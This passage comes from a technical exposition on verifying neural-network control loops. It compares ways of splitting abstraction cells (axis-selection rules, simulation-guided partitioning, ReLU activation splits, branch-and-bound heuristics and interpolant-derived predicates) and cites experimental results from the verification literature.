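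Halving every cell is wasteful. A verifier can keep the guarantee by halving only the widest cell on each spurious path, cutting that cell's longest edge. A path that reaches an unsafe cell within T steps must contain a cell that is still too wide, since otherwise the path would stay within the margin. In a bounded region, the verifier can cut such wide cells only finitely many times. This argument does not apply to a verifier that always halves the cell where the path breaks, because that cell may already be small while a wider cell elsewhere on the path causes the spurious path.

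### Choosing the axis

With several state variables, cells are usually boxes, and the simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. This keeps the cells from becoming long and thin, but the longest edge may belong to a variable that has no effect on safety.

If the running example has a second coordinate y that ranges from 0 to 16 and never changes, one cut at x = 4 still completes the proof. But M is now a box 6 wide in x and 16 wide in y, so the longest-edge rule first cuts it at y = 8. Both halves contain the same spurious path as before and are 8 wide in y, still more than 6, so the rule cuts each along y again. The resulting four boxes are 4 wide in y, so the rule then cuts each along x. In total, it makes seven cuts and splits M into eight cells. With k such coordinates, there are 4^k boxes before the first cut along x and 2·4^k cells at the end, or 2,048 cells for k = 5.

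The rule also depends on units. If y were measured in units four times as large, it would range from 0 to 4, and the first cut would be along x. Measuring each edge relative to its original length removes this dependence. All edges of M then start equal, and even if x comes last in every tie, the rule cuts each irrelevant coordinate only once before cutting x. Cutting every axis at once produces the same cells in a single round.

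A sensitivity rule estimates how much each coordinate affects the network's output. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from ReluVal, a verifier for single networks. This version multiplies the gradient of the network's output along each axis by the cell's width along that axis, and cuts along the axis where the product, called the smear, is largest. In the feedback version of the running example, the control u does not depend on y, so y has a smear of zero and the first cut is along x.

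| Rule | Cells from M, one irrelevant coordinate | Cells from M, k irrelevant coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | 8 | 2·4^k |
| Longest relative edge, ties against x | 4 | 2·2^k |
| Every axis at once | 4 | 2·2^k |
| Largest effect on the control | 2 | 2 |

If the verifier measured the effect on the next state instead of the control, y would score 16, because it maps to itself with slope 1. x would score only 3 at the centre of M, where the slope of f is 1/2. The rule would cut y until it was 2 wide and end with 16 cells, more than the longest-edge rule produces.

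Another shortcut is to halve only the variables that appear in the safety property. In the example the property is x < 7, so this rule never cuts y. The rule fails when a variable outside the property affects one that appears in it. In the mountain car, the goal is defined only by the car's position, but whether the car reaches the top also depends on its speed. A verifier that never cuts the speed leaves slow and fast cars in the same cell, however finely it cuts the position. The Lipschitz guarantee also no longer applies, because the cells don't shrink along the variables that are never cut.

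### Following simulations forwards

Simulation can show which cells have loose bounds. Everett and colleagues use it in what they call a greedy simulation-guided partitioner for neural feedback loops. Their method builds no graph. It divides only the set of initial states, follows each piece for a fixed number of steps and encloses the states it can reach at each step in a box. The partitioner works as follows:

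1. **Simulate.** Draw random initial states, run the closed loop from each, and draw the smallest box around the simulated states at every time step.
2. **Bound.** Compute guaranteed boxes for the whole initial set and put the set on a list.
3. **Choose.** Take from the list the piece whose guaranteed box extends furthest beyond the simulated box at the last step.
4. **Keep or halve.** If all the guaranteed boxes of this piece lie inside the simulated ones, keep the piece as it is. Otherwise halve it, compute guaranteed boxes for both halves and add them to the list.
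5. **Repeat** until the list is empty or the budget runs out. The result at each time step is the union of the guaranteed boxes of all pieces.

The simulations only determine where to cut. The pieces together always cover the whole initial set, so a poor sample can lead to unnecessary cuts but cannot make the result unsound. The halving step does not specify which axis to cut along.

Everett and colleagues show the greedy partitioner's results only in pictures, where the guaranteed boxes tighten around the simulated states and the cuts are uneven. They give numerical results for a uniform grid, which show how much unguided cutting can achieve. The test system was a double integrator, in which the control sets the acceleration of a point on a line, with a controller network of two layers of five neurons. They combined the grid with a fast method of bounding the loop, based on linear programming,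 and a tighter one, based on semidefinite programming. The error is the area of the guaranteed box divided by that of the simulated box, minus 1.

| Bounding method | Pieces | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| Linear | 16 | 34 | 0.263 s |
| Semidefinite | 1 | 207 | 42.6 s |
| Semidefinite | 16 | 12 | 670 s |

The fast method with sixteen pieces gave a tighter result than the slow method with one piece, in less than a hundredth of the time. The time is proportional to the number of pieces, so if guidance achieves the same tightness with fewer pieces, it reduces the time by almost the same factor.

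The stopping test in step 4 is suited to finding a tight overall box, but a tight box does not always prove safety. Suppose some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. The simulated box spans both groups, so it contains the obstacle. A piece's guaranteed box may then hit the obstacle and still lie entirely inside the simulated box, in which case the partitioner stops refining that piece. For a safety proof, the test should check whether the guaranteed box touches an unsafe state.

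### Following simulations backwards

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, trained a ground robot's controller to steer around an obstacle in this way. Forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but could not prove the robot safe, because its boxes spanned the runs on both sides of the obstacle. Cutting the initial set in two would have worked only if the cut exactly followed the network's decision boundary. They instead worked backwards from the obstacle and enclosed all states from which the network might steer into it. With 12 pieces, this took 2 seconds. None of the enclosures touched the initial states, so the robot was safe over the period they analysed.

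Working backwards is awkward because a ReLU network has no inverse. An output of 0, for instance, may come from any negative input. Rober and colleagues first ignore the network and compute a box of all states from which some permitted control leads to the target. They then bound the network over this box, which is often so large that the bounds are loose. Their guided partitioner cuts it up:

1. Sample states from the box, simulate them with the real network, and draw a smaller box Q around those that hit the target.
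2. Take the piece that extends furthest from Q. At first, the only piece is the whole box.
3. If the piece contains sampled hits, cut it so that all of them are on one side. Otherwise halve it.
4. Mark a new piece as finished if it is below a minimum volume, or if the network bounds show that none of its states can reach the target.
5. Repeat until the permitted number of pieces is reached or the furthest piece needs no more cutting.

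The useful cuts are outside Q, where they can remove states that only seem able to reach the target. Cutting inside Q would be pointless because the final enclosure is a single box around all states that may hit the target, so it must contain Q however tight the network bounds are.

On the double integrator, the guided partitioner took 2 seconds to match the error of a 100 × 100 grid, the best the method can achieve. A uniform 12 × 12 grid had not reached that error after 5 seconds. The advantage was larger for a quadrotor with six state variables. The coarsest uniform grid that proved it safe divided each variable into five intervals, for a total of 15,625 pieces, and took 1,365 seconds. Guided partitioning took 28 seconds with a budget of 750 pieces. Both runs used the same improvements to the linear programming, so the speed-up of almost 50 times is due to where the cuts were made. Rober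 and colleagues' headline speed-up of more than 100 times also includes those improvements.

In two dimensions, a plain grid wastes fewer cells than in higher dimensions and can beat refinement, as it did on the mountain car. With six variables, dividing each variable's range into five intervals instead of four nearly quadruples the number of cells, whereas a guided method can leave most of the space coarse. *Hierarchical Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics via Predicted Reachability* (2026) uses the same idea for planning, cutting finely only around the agent's current state and its likely route, down to a minimum cell size. A planner can do this because it needs fine cells only along one route, whereas a safety verifier has to cover every run.

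Splitting cells cannot remove all the error if the verifier merges the pieces after every time step. Rober and colleagues merge them into one axis-aligned box, which includes states that cannot reach the target, so even the lowest error in the double-integrator experiment was above zero. The Lipschitz argument does not cover this error because it assumes that the verifier keeps the cells separate.

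The cut in step 3 puts all sampled hits on one side, which resembles separating the failure-leading states. Using it to split M would have its own weakness. States from 6 upwards step into U, but the lowest sampled hit will almost always be slightly above 6. A cut at that hit would leave a few failure-leading states in the same cell as the reachable ones, so the path A, M, U would remain. Halving M at 4 avoids this.

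### Cells that need different cuts

A cell can remain undecided for two reasons, and Geng and colleagues cut it differently in each case. A mixed cell contains some initial states whose runs satisfy the property and others whose runs violate it, so no bound can decide the cell as a whole. In a loose cell, all runs have the same outcome, but the bounds are too wide to show it.

Their systems are controlled by networks that take only camera images as input. No equation describes how a physical state produces an image, so they train a network, called a deterministic world model, to generate the image from the state. The verifier analyses a loop of world model, controller and physics over 20 steps. As in the forward partitioner, it divides the initial set and follows each piece. A proof covers the loop with the world model, not the real camera. On three of the four test systems, runs with the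 world model differed from real ones by less than 1 per cent of the state range on average, while on the fourth, a braking car, they differed by about 4.5 per cent.

To tell mixed cells from loose ones, the verifier simulates 1,000 runs and fits a Gaussian process to the margin by which each run satisfies or violates the property. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value at new points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, the verifier treats the cell as mixed and cuts it along the axis where the prediction varies most. It treats every other undecided cell as loose.

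For a loose cell, the predicted margin is a poor guide because it contains no information about the error in the bounds. For example, in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the property limits only the pole's angle, and the cart's velocity hardly affects whether a run satisfies it. But the velocity moves the cart in later images, so a wide range of velocities produces a wide range of possible images and loose bounds on the control. Cutting only the variables in the property, or only those that affect safety, would never reduce this looseness. The smear of the velocity is zero because a single image does not show the velocity.

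Geng and colleagues choose which axis to cut by comparing simulated runs. For each axis, the verifier halves the cell, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' control actions over all steps. It then cuts along the axis with the largest sum. This takes two simulations per axis, which is little work compared with bounding a cell over 20 steps.

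The running example shows why one step may not be enough. Halving M along x gives halves with centres 2.5 and 5.5, and the network's control happens to be −0.25 at both, so after one step x would score no better than the irrelevant coordinate y. The runs then continue to 2.25 and 5.25, where the controls are −0.125 and −0.875, so from the second step onwards x has a positive score while the score of y stays at zero.

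On CartPole, which has four state variables, cutting every axis left 21.88 per cent of the initial set undecided after 800 seconds of computing time. The action-guided rule left 8.18 per cent and was the only rule tested that settled 90 per cent of the set in that time. The other rules included cutting the widest axis, cutting the axis with the largest smear, choosing the axis by predicted margin alone, and a version of the greedy simulation-guided partitioner that halves the widest axis.

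The method used to bound each cell also affects these results. On CartPole, the fastest method tested took 0.07 seconds per cell, but its margins were about 50 times as wide as those from the method Geng and colleagues chose, which took 0.81 seconds. A tighter method narrowed the chosen method's margins by only about a quarter and took 53 seconds. At these speeds, 800 seconds is enough to bound almost a thousand cells with the chosen method but only 15 with the tighter one.

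To save further time, the verifier starts with cells that are large and likely to be settled, and cuts a cell without bounding it if the predicted sign is uncertain. It also stops cutting at a minimum width, which for CartPole is 1/64 of the initial range in each variable. This ensures that the loop stops, but it may leave some cells undecided and end without a proof or a real failure.

### Moving the cut away from the middle

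A verifier may do better to cut a cell where the network's behaviour changes than at the middle, which has no special connection to that behaviour. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) takes this approach for policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Its abstraction labels each transition with a range of probabilities and gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the probability of some action varies too much within a cell, the range is wide and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

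The verifier keeps splitting a cell until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen limit. For each split, it samples 1,000 states in the cell and computes the network's action probabilities for them. It sorts the samples along each permitted direction and searches for the cut that best separates states where the action is likely from those where it is unlikely. It scores the candidate cuts by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well a yes-or-no label matches a probability, and uses the direction and position with the best score.

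Such a cut can fall very close to the edge of the cell and remove only a thin slice. Bacci and Parker therefore set a minimum size for each slice relative to the cell's width, which guarantees some progress, though less than halving does. If a slice may be as small as a tenth of the width, the larger piece can keep nine tenths, and it can take seven cuts to shrink the cell as much as one halving does.

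The table shows Bacci and Parker's results over seven steps for a car that follows another at a safe distance. Octagons are cells that may also have diagonal edges. For the custom shapes, Bacci and Parker chose the edge directions to suit the policy.

| Cell shape | Permitted variation | Cells | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 min |
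| Rectangles | 0.33 | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 2,662 | 0.12 | 52 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Custom | 0.5 | 2,809 | 0.16 | 48 min |
| Custom | 0.33 | 6,710 | 0.038 | 113 min |

Reducing the permitted variation by a third nearly tripled the number of cells for rectangles and octagons, and lowered the bound to about a quarter. Diagonal cuts needed about a third fewer cells and also gave better bounds. Bacci and Parker do not compare their cuts with plain halving, so the table does not show how much the choice of position contributed.

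Their rule splits a cell based on how much the policy varies within it, whether or not the cell lies on a path to failure. It can therefore create many cells in regions where the policy changes sharply but every action is safe, and it can leave a dangerous cell whole. In one test with a bouncing ball, the policy's probabilities varied so little over large rectangles that the rule stopped splitting them, although some overlapped the unsafe region. When the verifier also merged new cells into earlier ones that contained them, the bound on the failure probability was 0.63. With octagons instead of rectangles and the same merging, the bound was 0, which proved the policy safe for the 20 steps considered.

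## Cutting along ReLU activation boundaries

In a ReLU network, the verifier can cut a cell along a boundary where a unit switches on or off. The unit is linear on each side, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

In the running example, the only ReLU switches at x = 5. Cutting M there completes the proof, but only because 5 lies between 2 and 5.6. The rule does not use the initial states, the unsafe states or the spurious path to choose the cut.

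### One affine map for each activation pattern

An activation pattern fixes which units are on and which are off, so each unit either outputs 0 or passes on its total unchanged. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ contain the weights and b₁ and b₂ the constants. This is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Each further layer contributes another matrix of weights and another D. The pattern also imposes one linear inequality per unit, because the total of a unit that is on must be positive and the total of a unit that is off must not be. The states that share a pattern therefore form a polyhedron, and the whole network consists of polyhedra with one affine map on each.

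A ReLU unit in the first layer switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a hyperplane, which is a point for one state variable and a straight line for two. A deeper unit depends on the outputs of earlier units, so its boundary is flat only where no earlier unit switches. For example, if a deeper unit has pre-activation z = max(0, x₁) + x₂ − 1, its boundary is the line x₂ = 1 for negative x₁ and the line x₂ = 1 − x₁ for positive x₁. The unit is on above this bent line. That region is not convex, so no single polyhedron can describe it.

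*PREMAP* (2024), a method for approximating the set of inputs that lead to given outputs, replaces the bent surface with a flat one. It bounds the unit's total from above and below by affine functions and cuts where one of these bounds, or an affine function between them, equals zero. In the example, if x₁ lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, x₁) is at most (x₁ + 1)/2, so z is at most x₂ + (x₁ − 1)/2. The unit is certainly off where this upper bound is negative but may be on or off where it is positive, so cutting where the bound equals zero fixes the unit in only one of the two new cells.

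A network with N units has 2^N combinations of on and off, but most of them usually occur for no state. With m units in a single layer and d state variables, the number of patterns is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m units. To see why, add the m hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes divide the new one into pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. Since the new hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the whole space, the largest possible number of regions R satisfies R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1), and the sum above is the solution. For 64 units and 4 state variables it gives 679,121 regions, compared with about 1.8·10^19 combinations.

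The formula does not apply to deeper networks. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) cite N^n as a better rough estimate than 2^N of the number of regions in a network with n inputs and N ReLU units. They add that no method has been shown to predict this number accurately without listing the regions, and that a few hundred units can produce between 100,000 and a million regions.

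### What fixing a unit does to the bounds

For g(x) = max(0, x) − x on [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, by [0, 1] and [−1, 1], and adds the results to get [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. If the verifier splits at 0 and replaces the unit with the matching linear piece, g becomes −x on the left and x − x = 0 on the right, so the bounds on both pieces are exact.

The replacement matters as much as the cut. Without it, interval arithmetic still bounds x and −x separately, so its lower bound on any interval [a, b] to the right of 0 is a − b. On [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1]. Repeated halving needs 128 pieces to the right of 0 to prove that g never falls below −0.01, and it can never prove that g is at least 0, which the unit split proves with two pieces.

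The same holds for the feedback version of the running example. On (1, 5], bounding x and u separately gives (−0.5, 5.5), which leaves a false edge to (5, 7). With the unit fixed as off, substituting u = 1 − x/2 gives the exact range (1.5, 3.5], which removes that edge.

Many verifiers use a tighter approximation than intervals. If a unit's total z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These three conditions describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the unit's graph. For g, the triangle gives the exact range without a split. Errors appear when the verifier approximates several units separately. For example, p(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) on [−2, 2] has the true range [0, 2], but using a separate triangle for each unit gives [−0.25, 2.25].

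Now split the first unit, which switches at −1. On the off side the second unit is off too, so p = 0. On the on side, the lower bound depends on how the verifier uses the condition x ≥ −1:

- If it only replaces the first unit with x + 1, it still allows x = −2, and the lower bound falls to −1.
- If it also enforces x ≥ −1 when it computes the final bound, the lower bound returns to −0.25.
- If it also recomputes the second unit's triangle for [−1, 2], it gets the exact value, 0.

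*PREMAP* enforces the condition with a Lagrange multiplier. On the side where z ≥ 0, the term −βz is never positive for β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid. The verifier searches for the β that gives the tightest bound. In one test, the method looked for polytopes of altered images that a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units was certain to classify correctly. For pixel changes of up to 0.07, the multiplier reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time from 131 to 29 seconds, with coverage of about 75 per cent in both cases.

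A split can narrow the interval for a unit's total and still make the result worse. CROWN, a widely used bounding method, replaces the lower side of the triangle with a single line, typically y ≥ z if u exceeds −l and y ≥ 0 otherwise. For z in [−2, 1] it uses y ≥ 0. If a split narrows the interval to [−0.5, 1], it switches to y ≥ z, which is weaker for every negative z. Davis, Zhou and colleagues warn of this effect in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). A verifier can avoid a worse result by keeping the old bound on the output whenever it is better, because a bound that holds on a whole cell also holds on each part.

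### Ranking the units

The verifier can also split a cell on a unit temporarily while it checks whether an edge exists, then discard the pieces. This method, called branch and bound, deletes false edges without adding cells to the graph. The verifier first bounds the network over the cell. If the result is inconclusive, it picks an undecided unit and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. It continues until it has ruled out the edge in every subproblem or found a real state that takes the edge. Splitting k times along every branch produces 2^k subproblems, so the choice of units matters.

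The simplest rules measure how loose each unit's approximation is. At z = 0, where the error is greatest, the triangle has height −ul/(u − l). This is 0.5 for a unit with bounds −1 and 1, but about 0.1 for one with bounds −0.1 and 10. The Polarity rule selects units whose bounds are most evenly balanced around zero. Neither measure accounts for how much the unit influences the output.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents BaBSR, a rule that estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. BaBSR scores all units with one backward pass through the network, which finds each unit's weight in the bound. A unit's score combines the height of its triangle relaxation, multiplied by this weight, with the effect of its bias. The estimate is rough because it ignores how a split changes the terms from earlier layers.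 When all scores are close to zero, Bunel and colleagues consider them unreliable and suggest another rule, such as a random choice that favours certain layers.

Trial splits take more time but directly measure a split's effect on the bounds. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) shortlists units with BaBSR, tries splitting each one, and computes the resulting bounds. Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the search, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems. One of their scores is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other units fixed in each half. A split that fixes five units on each side scores 2.3, while one that fixes nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8.

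Balanced splits also help when several processors share the work. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) compares a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. Both take 310 seconds in total, but on two processors the balanced split finishes almost twice as fast.

A trial split can be useful even if the verifier discards it. If some other unit is on in both halves, it must be on in the whole subproblem, so the verifier can fix it as on without splitting on it. Davis and colleagues use this inference in Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, but not in α-β-CROWN, where narrower bounds on a unit may loosen the result.

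Looking ahead helped most on hard problems. On one benchmark of 235 problems, it raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. On another benchmark, it cut the time for a hard problem from 538 seconds to 66 but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. In α-β-CROWN, the baseline was FSB, which already looks one split ahead. Across six image networks, the number of solved problems rose by at most one per network, and the average time on problems that needed splitting fell by 8 to 22 per cent.

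A verifier can also learn from earlier searches. Pseudo-Impact records how much splitting each unit has helped so far. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) trains an agent by reinforcement learning, starting with demonstrations from the existing rules. The agent's penalty for a split is the number of splits below it in the search tree, divided by the number in a complete tree. The table shows the results on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The averages count every unsolved query as one hour.

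| Rule | Unsolved, of 170 safety queries | Average time | Unsolved, of 2,970 robustness queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 23 | 693 s | 122 | 328 s |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 s | 176 | 377 s |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 s | 144 | 349 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63 | 1,347 s | 563 | 750 s |

The agent solved the most queries, but only slightly more than Polarity, and training took about two hours for each of the two query sets. Training is easier to justify in a refinement loop, which runs thousands of similar queries on the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also uses this similarity by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of on and off units that an earlier search has ruled out. A combination that is impossible in a cell is also impossible in every part of that cell, so the verifier can keep these conflicts after a split.

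*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) concerns the order in which the verifier explores subproblems. With a good order, the verifier can find a real failure early, but it must still close every subproblem to prove the property. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) extends the BaBSR estimate to properties such as global robustness, which compare the network's behaviour on two inputs.

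### When unit splits beat input splits

An input split, such as halving, divides a state variable's range. One split can fix many units as active or inactive if there are few inputs, whereas a unit split is certain to fix only one. With hundreds of inputs, narrowing one input's range hardly changes any unit's weighted sum, so input splitting scales poorly, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* finds.

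*PREMAP* compares the two directly on three control tasks. The goal was to find polytopes that contain only states in which the controller chooses a given action and that together cover at least 75 per cent of those states.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, unit splits | Time, input splits | Time, unit splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 128 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
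| Lunar Lander | 8 | 128 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Input splits needed far fewer pieces than unit splits on every task. They still took longer on Lunar Lander, because the method tries every input before each cut and keeps the best one. On images with 784 inputs, this search could exceed a GPU's memory, so *PREMAP* uses unit splits there.

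Bunel and colleagues found similar results on ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. Halving the input region along its longest edge did about as well as splitting units when both methods recomputed their bounds after every split. Better bounds made a larger difference. A unit-splitting method that recomputed all its bounds clearly outperformed Planet, an earlier tool that split units in the same way without recomputing them all. The best method halved whichever input most improved an estimated bound when split. It solved 98.4 per cent of 188 properties within an hour, while the unit-splitting tool Reluplex solved 79.3 per cent in two hours. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) likewise finds plain input splitting fast on benchmarks with 4 and 5 inputs.

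With many inputs, however, splitting on ReLU units works better than splitting the input region. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only unit splits. The largest image networks Davis and colleagues tested had more than 30 million parameters, and on one of the benchmarks α-β-CROWN solved 130 of 200 problems within six minutes each.

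Most learned dynamics models in the preceding sections have two to six state variables, which favours input splits. Unit splits become attractive if the model takes an image or a long history as input, or if the proof leaves no margin, as with g ≥ 0. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting by activation gives a complete method only for piecewise-linear units. A smooth unit such as tanh remains curved on both sides of any cut. Input splits work with every kind of unit.

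### Affine regions as cells

Instead of splitting units as the need arises, a verifier can use all the affine regions as cells from the start. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, reachable polyhedral marching, finds them one by one:

1. Choose a state, read off its activation pattern, and write down the polyhedron and affine map of that pattern.
2. Use linear programs to find which of the inequalities form actual faces of the polyhedron.
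3. For each face, flip the units that switch there to obtain the pattern of the neighbouring region.
4. Repeat until there are no new neighbours.

The algorithm can stop as soon as it finds a region containing an unsafe result, whereas layer-by-layer methods return no results until they finish. Vincent and Schwager applied it to a model of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. The closed loop had about 100,000 affine regions, a hundred times as many as in earlier work on such systems.

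To prove stability, the method starts from a small set around a stable fixed point and repeatedly adds the states that reach it in one step. If the model is continuous and has a continuous inverse, each set has only one preimage to follow, which made the method 16 times faster for a learned oscillator. The running example has such an inverse. Starting from [0, 5], the method would extend the set to 5.43, then 5.55, and so on towards 5.6. The inductive set [0, 5] is already enough to prove safety.

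Another approach looks for a Lyapunov function V, which decreases along every run towards the fixed point. The states with V below a given level then form an inductive set. If the dynamics are affine and V is linear on each piece, linear programs can check the condition region by region. In the running example with V(x) = |x − 2|, each step halves V up to x = 5. Above 5, the new value of V is 3.5x − 16, which is less than x − 2 only for x below 5.6. The condition holds in all of the first region but only in part of the second. The verifier can either restrict itself to the set [0, 5], where V is at most 3, or cut the second region at 5.6, where no unit switches.

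If the condition fails, dividing the regions gives V more pieces and so more freedom to satisfy it, but this may not be enough. Vincent and Schwager point to very small stable systems for which several Lyapunov methods find no valid function.

Listing exact regions can also be much slower than approximating them. For collision-avoidance networks with only 21 hidden units, an exact method cited by *PREMAP* took 6,363 seconds on average to find all states that lead to a given output, and needed 131 polytopes. *PREMAP* enclosed the same states in about a second, using one polytope whose volume was 4 per cent too large. If the given output is the next cell of a spurious path, these states are the failure-leading part, and a slightly enlarged enclosure suffices if it does not touch the reachable part.

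In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) keep the number of regions small by training their own small ReLU network to imitate a system of nonlinear differential equations. An SMT solver, which decides logical formulas that include arithmetic, then either proves that the network's error is at most ε everywhere or finds a state where it is larger, which they add to the training data. Once the bound is proved, the network's affine regions become the modes of a hybrid automaton, with an unknown disturbance of up to ε added to the dynamics.

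The method finds the regions by taking the units in turn and using two linear programs to check whether each unit's boundary crosses the current polyhedron. If it doesn't, only one branch of that unit is possible. The table shows how few combinations of branches remain for three of the paper's systems and for a random two-input network from Vincent and Schwager.

| Network | Hidden units | Combinations of on and off | Regions |
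|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 20 | 1,048,576 | 166 |
| Steam governor | 12 | 4,096 | 29 |
| Exponential | 28 | 268,435,456 | 12 |
| Second non-Lipschitz model | 22 | 4,194,304 | 32 |

Abate and colleagues proved all six test systems safe over a short period, in 19 to 308 seconds. Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, was faster on two of them. On a jet engine model, for example, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with their 215. Its error grew out of control on the exponential model, and it produced no result on the other three, two of which have an unbounded slope at some point. The technique Abate and colleagues used could also replace a large learned model with a smaller network, though they did not test this. If ε is too large for a proof, the verifier has to train a new network. The new network's regions may not fit inside the old ones, so strict refinement is not guaranteed.

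### When no boundary is left

Splitting on ReLU units eventually ends because a network has finitely many activation patterns. Once the verifier has fixed the activation of every unit in a polyhedral cell, a linear program determines exactly whether any state in the cell takes a given edge. *PREMAP* proves a similar completeness result for its own task with unit splits, but for input splits it proves only that positive answers are correct. These guarantees apply to a single question about the network and do not imply that the refinement loop ends, because exact edges remove only the errors caused by loose bounds.

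The model x' = 2x − 4 is affine everywhere, so it has no activation boundary to cut along, but its abstraction can still produce a spurious counterexample. The initial states are [2, 3], every x ≥ 7 is unsafe, and all states below 7 form one cell. The cell has an edge to the unsafe states because any state from 5.5 up steps to 7 or beyond. But the initial states step into [0, 2], and runs keep decreasing from there, so the path is spurious.

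A cut at any c from 3 to 4 would remove the spurious path. The states up to c include all initial states, and they step to at most 2c − 4, which is at most c when c ≤ 4. A network might compute the same function with a pair of units that switch at 0, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Cutting at 0 would leave the initial states in the same cell as 5.5, so the spurious path would remain.

A small change produces the same failure in the running example. Let the runs start anywhere in [0, 5.3], and let [0, 7) be a single cell. The model is still safe, because all these initial states are below the fixed point at 5.6. Cutting at 5 gives the cells [0, 5] and (5, 7), and the model is affine on each. The second cell contains both the initial states above 5 and the states from 6 upwards that step into U, so this cell alone produces a spurious path into U. Only a cut at a point from 5.3 to 5.6 would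 complete the proof, and the network has no activation boundary there. Cutting along an activation boundary that crosses the cell therefore guarantees strict refinement, but it doesn't guarantee that the spurious trace is removed or that refinement terminates.

Merging neurons has the same limitation because it simplifies the network but leaves the cells unchanged. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) merge units that affect the output in the same direction, choosing the new weights so that the output can only increase. If the smaller network produces a spurious counterexample, they split some of the merged units again. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the original output is 34x and the merged output is 70x. For x between 20 and 21,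 the original never exceeds 714, but the merged network reaches 1,400 and seems to violate a limit of 800. Splitting the unit would restore the original network. Cohen and colleagues instead raise the limit by 686, the least amount by which the merged output is certain to exceed the original. The merged output is at most 1,470, below the new limit of 1,486, so the proof succeeds without a split. The method in *Abstraction and Refinement*, which can also replace units with constants, was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than that of Elboher and colleagues. In the worst case, all these methods return to the original network, whose edges may be exact while the cells are still too coarse.

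The affine maps contain some information about where to cut inside a region. Solving x = 2x − 4 gives the fixed point 4, which is a successful cut, and the fixed points of the running example, 2 and 5.6, are successful cuts of M. With several state variables, a fixed point does not determine the direction of a cut. Suppose x* is a fixed point of x' = Ax + b, and w is a left eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ ≥ 0, so wA = λw. Each step multiplies w·(x − x*) by λ, which never reverses its sign, so a run that starts on one side of the hyperplane through x* with normal w does not cross to the other. This holds only while the run stays in the region where the map applies. The hyperplane may also have initial and unsafe states on the same side.

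## Taking predicates from a proof that the trace is impossible

A verifier can base the split on why the spurious path is impossible, instead of cutting along an activation boundary. It writes the path as a logical formula, has a solver prove that the formula cannot be satisfied, and derives new predicates from the proof. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) added this technique to Blast, a verifier for C programs, and checked programs of more than 130,000 lines, which methods with less compact abstractions could not handle.

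### Interpolants

In the running example, the formula for the spurious path A, M, U involves three states, x₀, x₁ and x₂. The first half requires x₀ to lie in [0, 1] and x₁ to equal f(x₀). The second half requires x₂ to equal f(x₁) and to be at least 7. No values satisfy both halves.

A Craig interpolant of two contradictory formulas is a condition that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only variables that occur in both. Here the only shared variable is x₁, the state in the cell where the path breaks, so the interpolant is a predicate that can split this cell.

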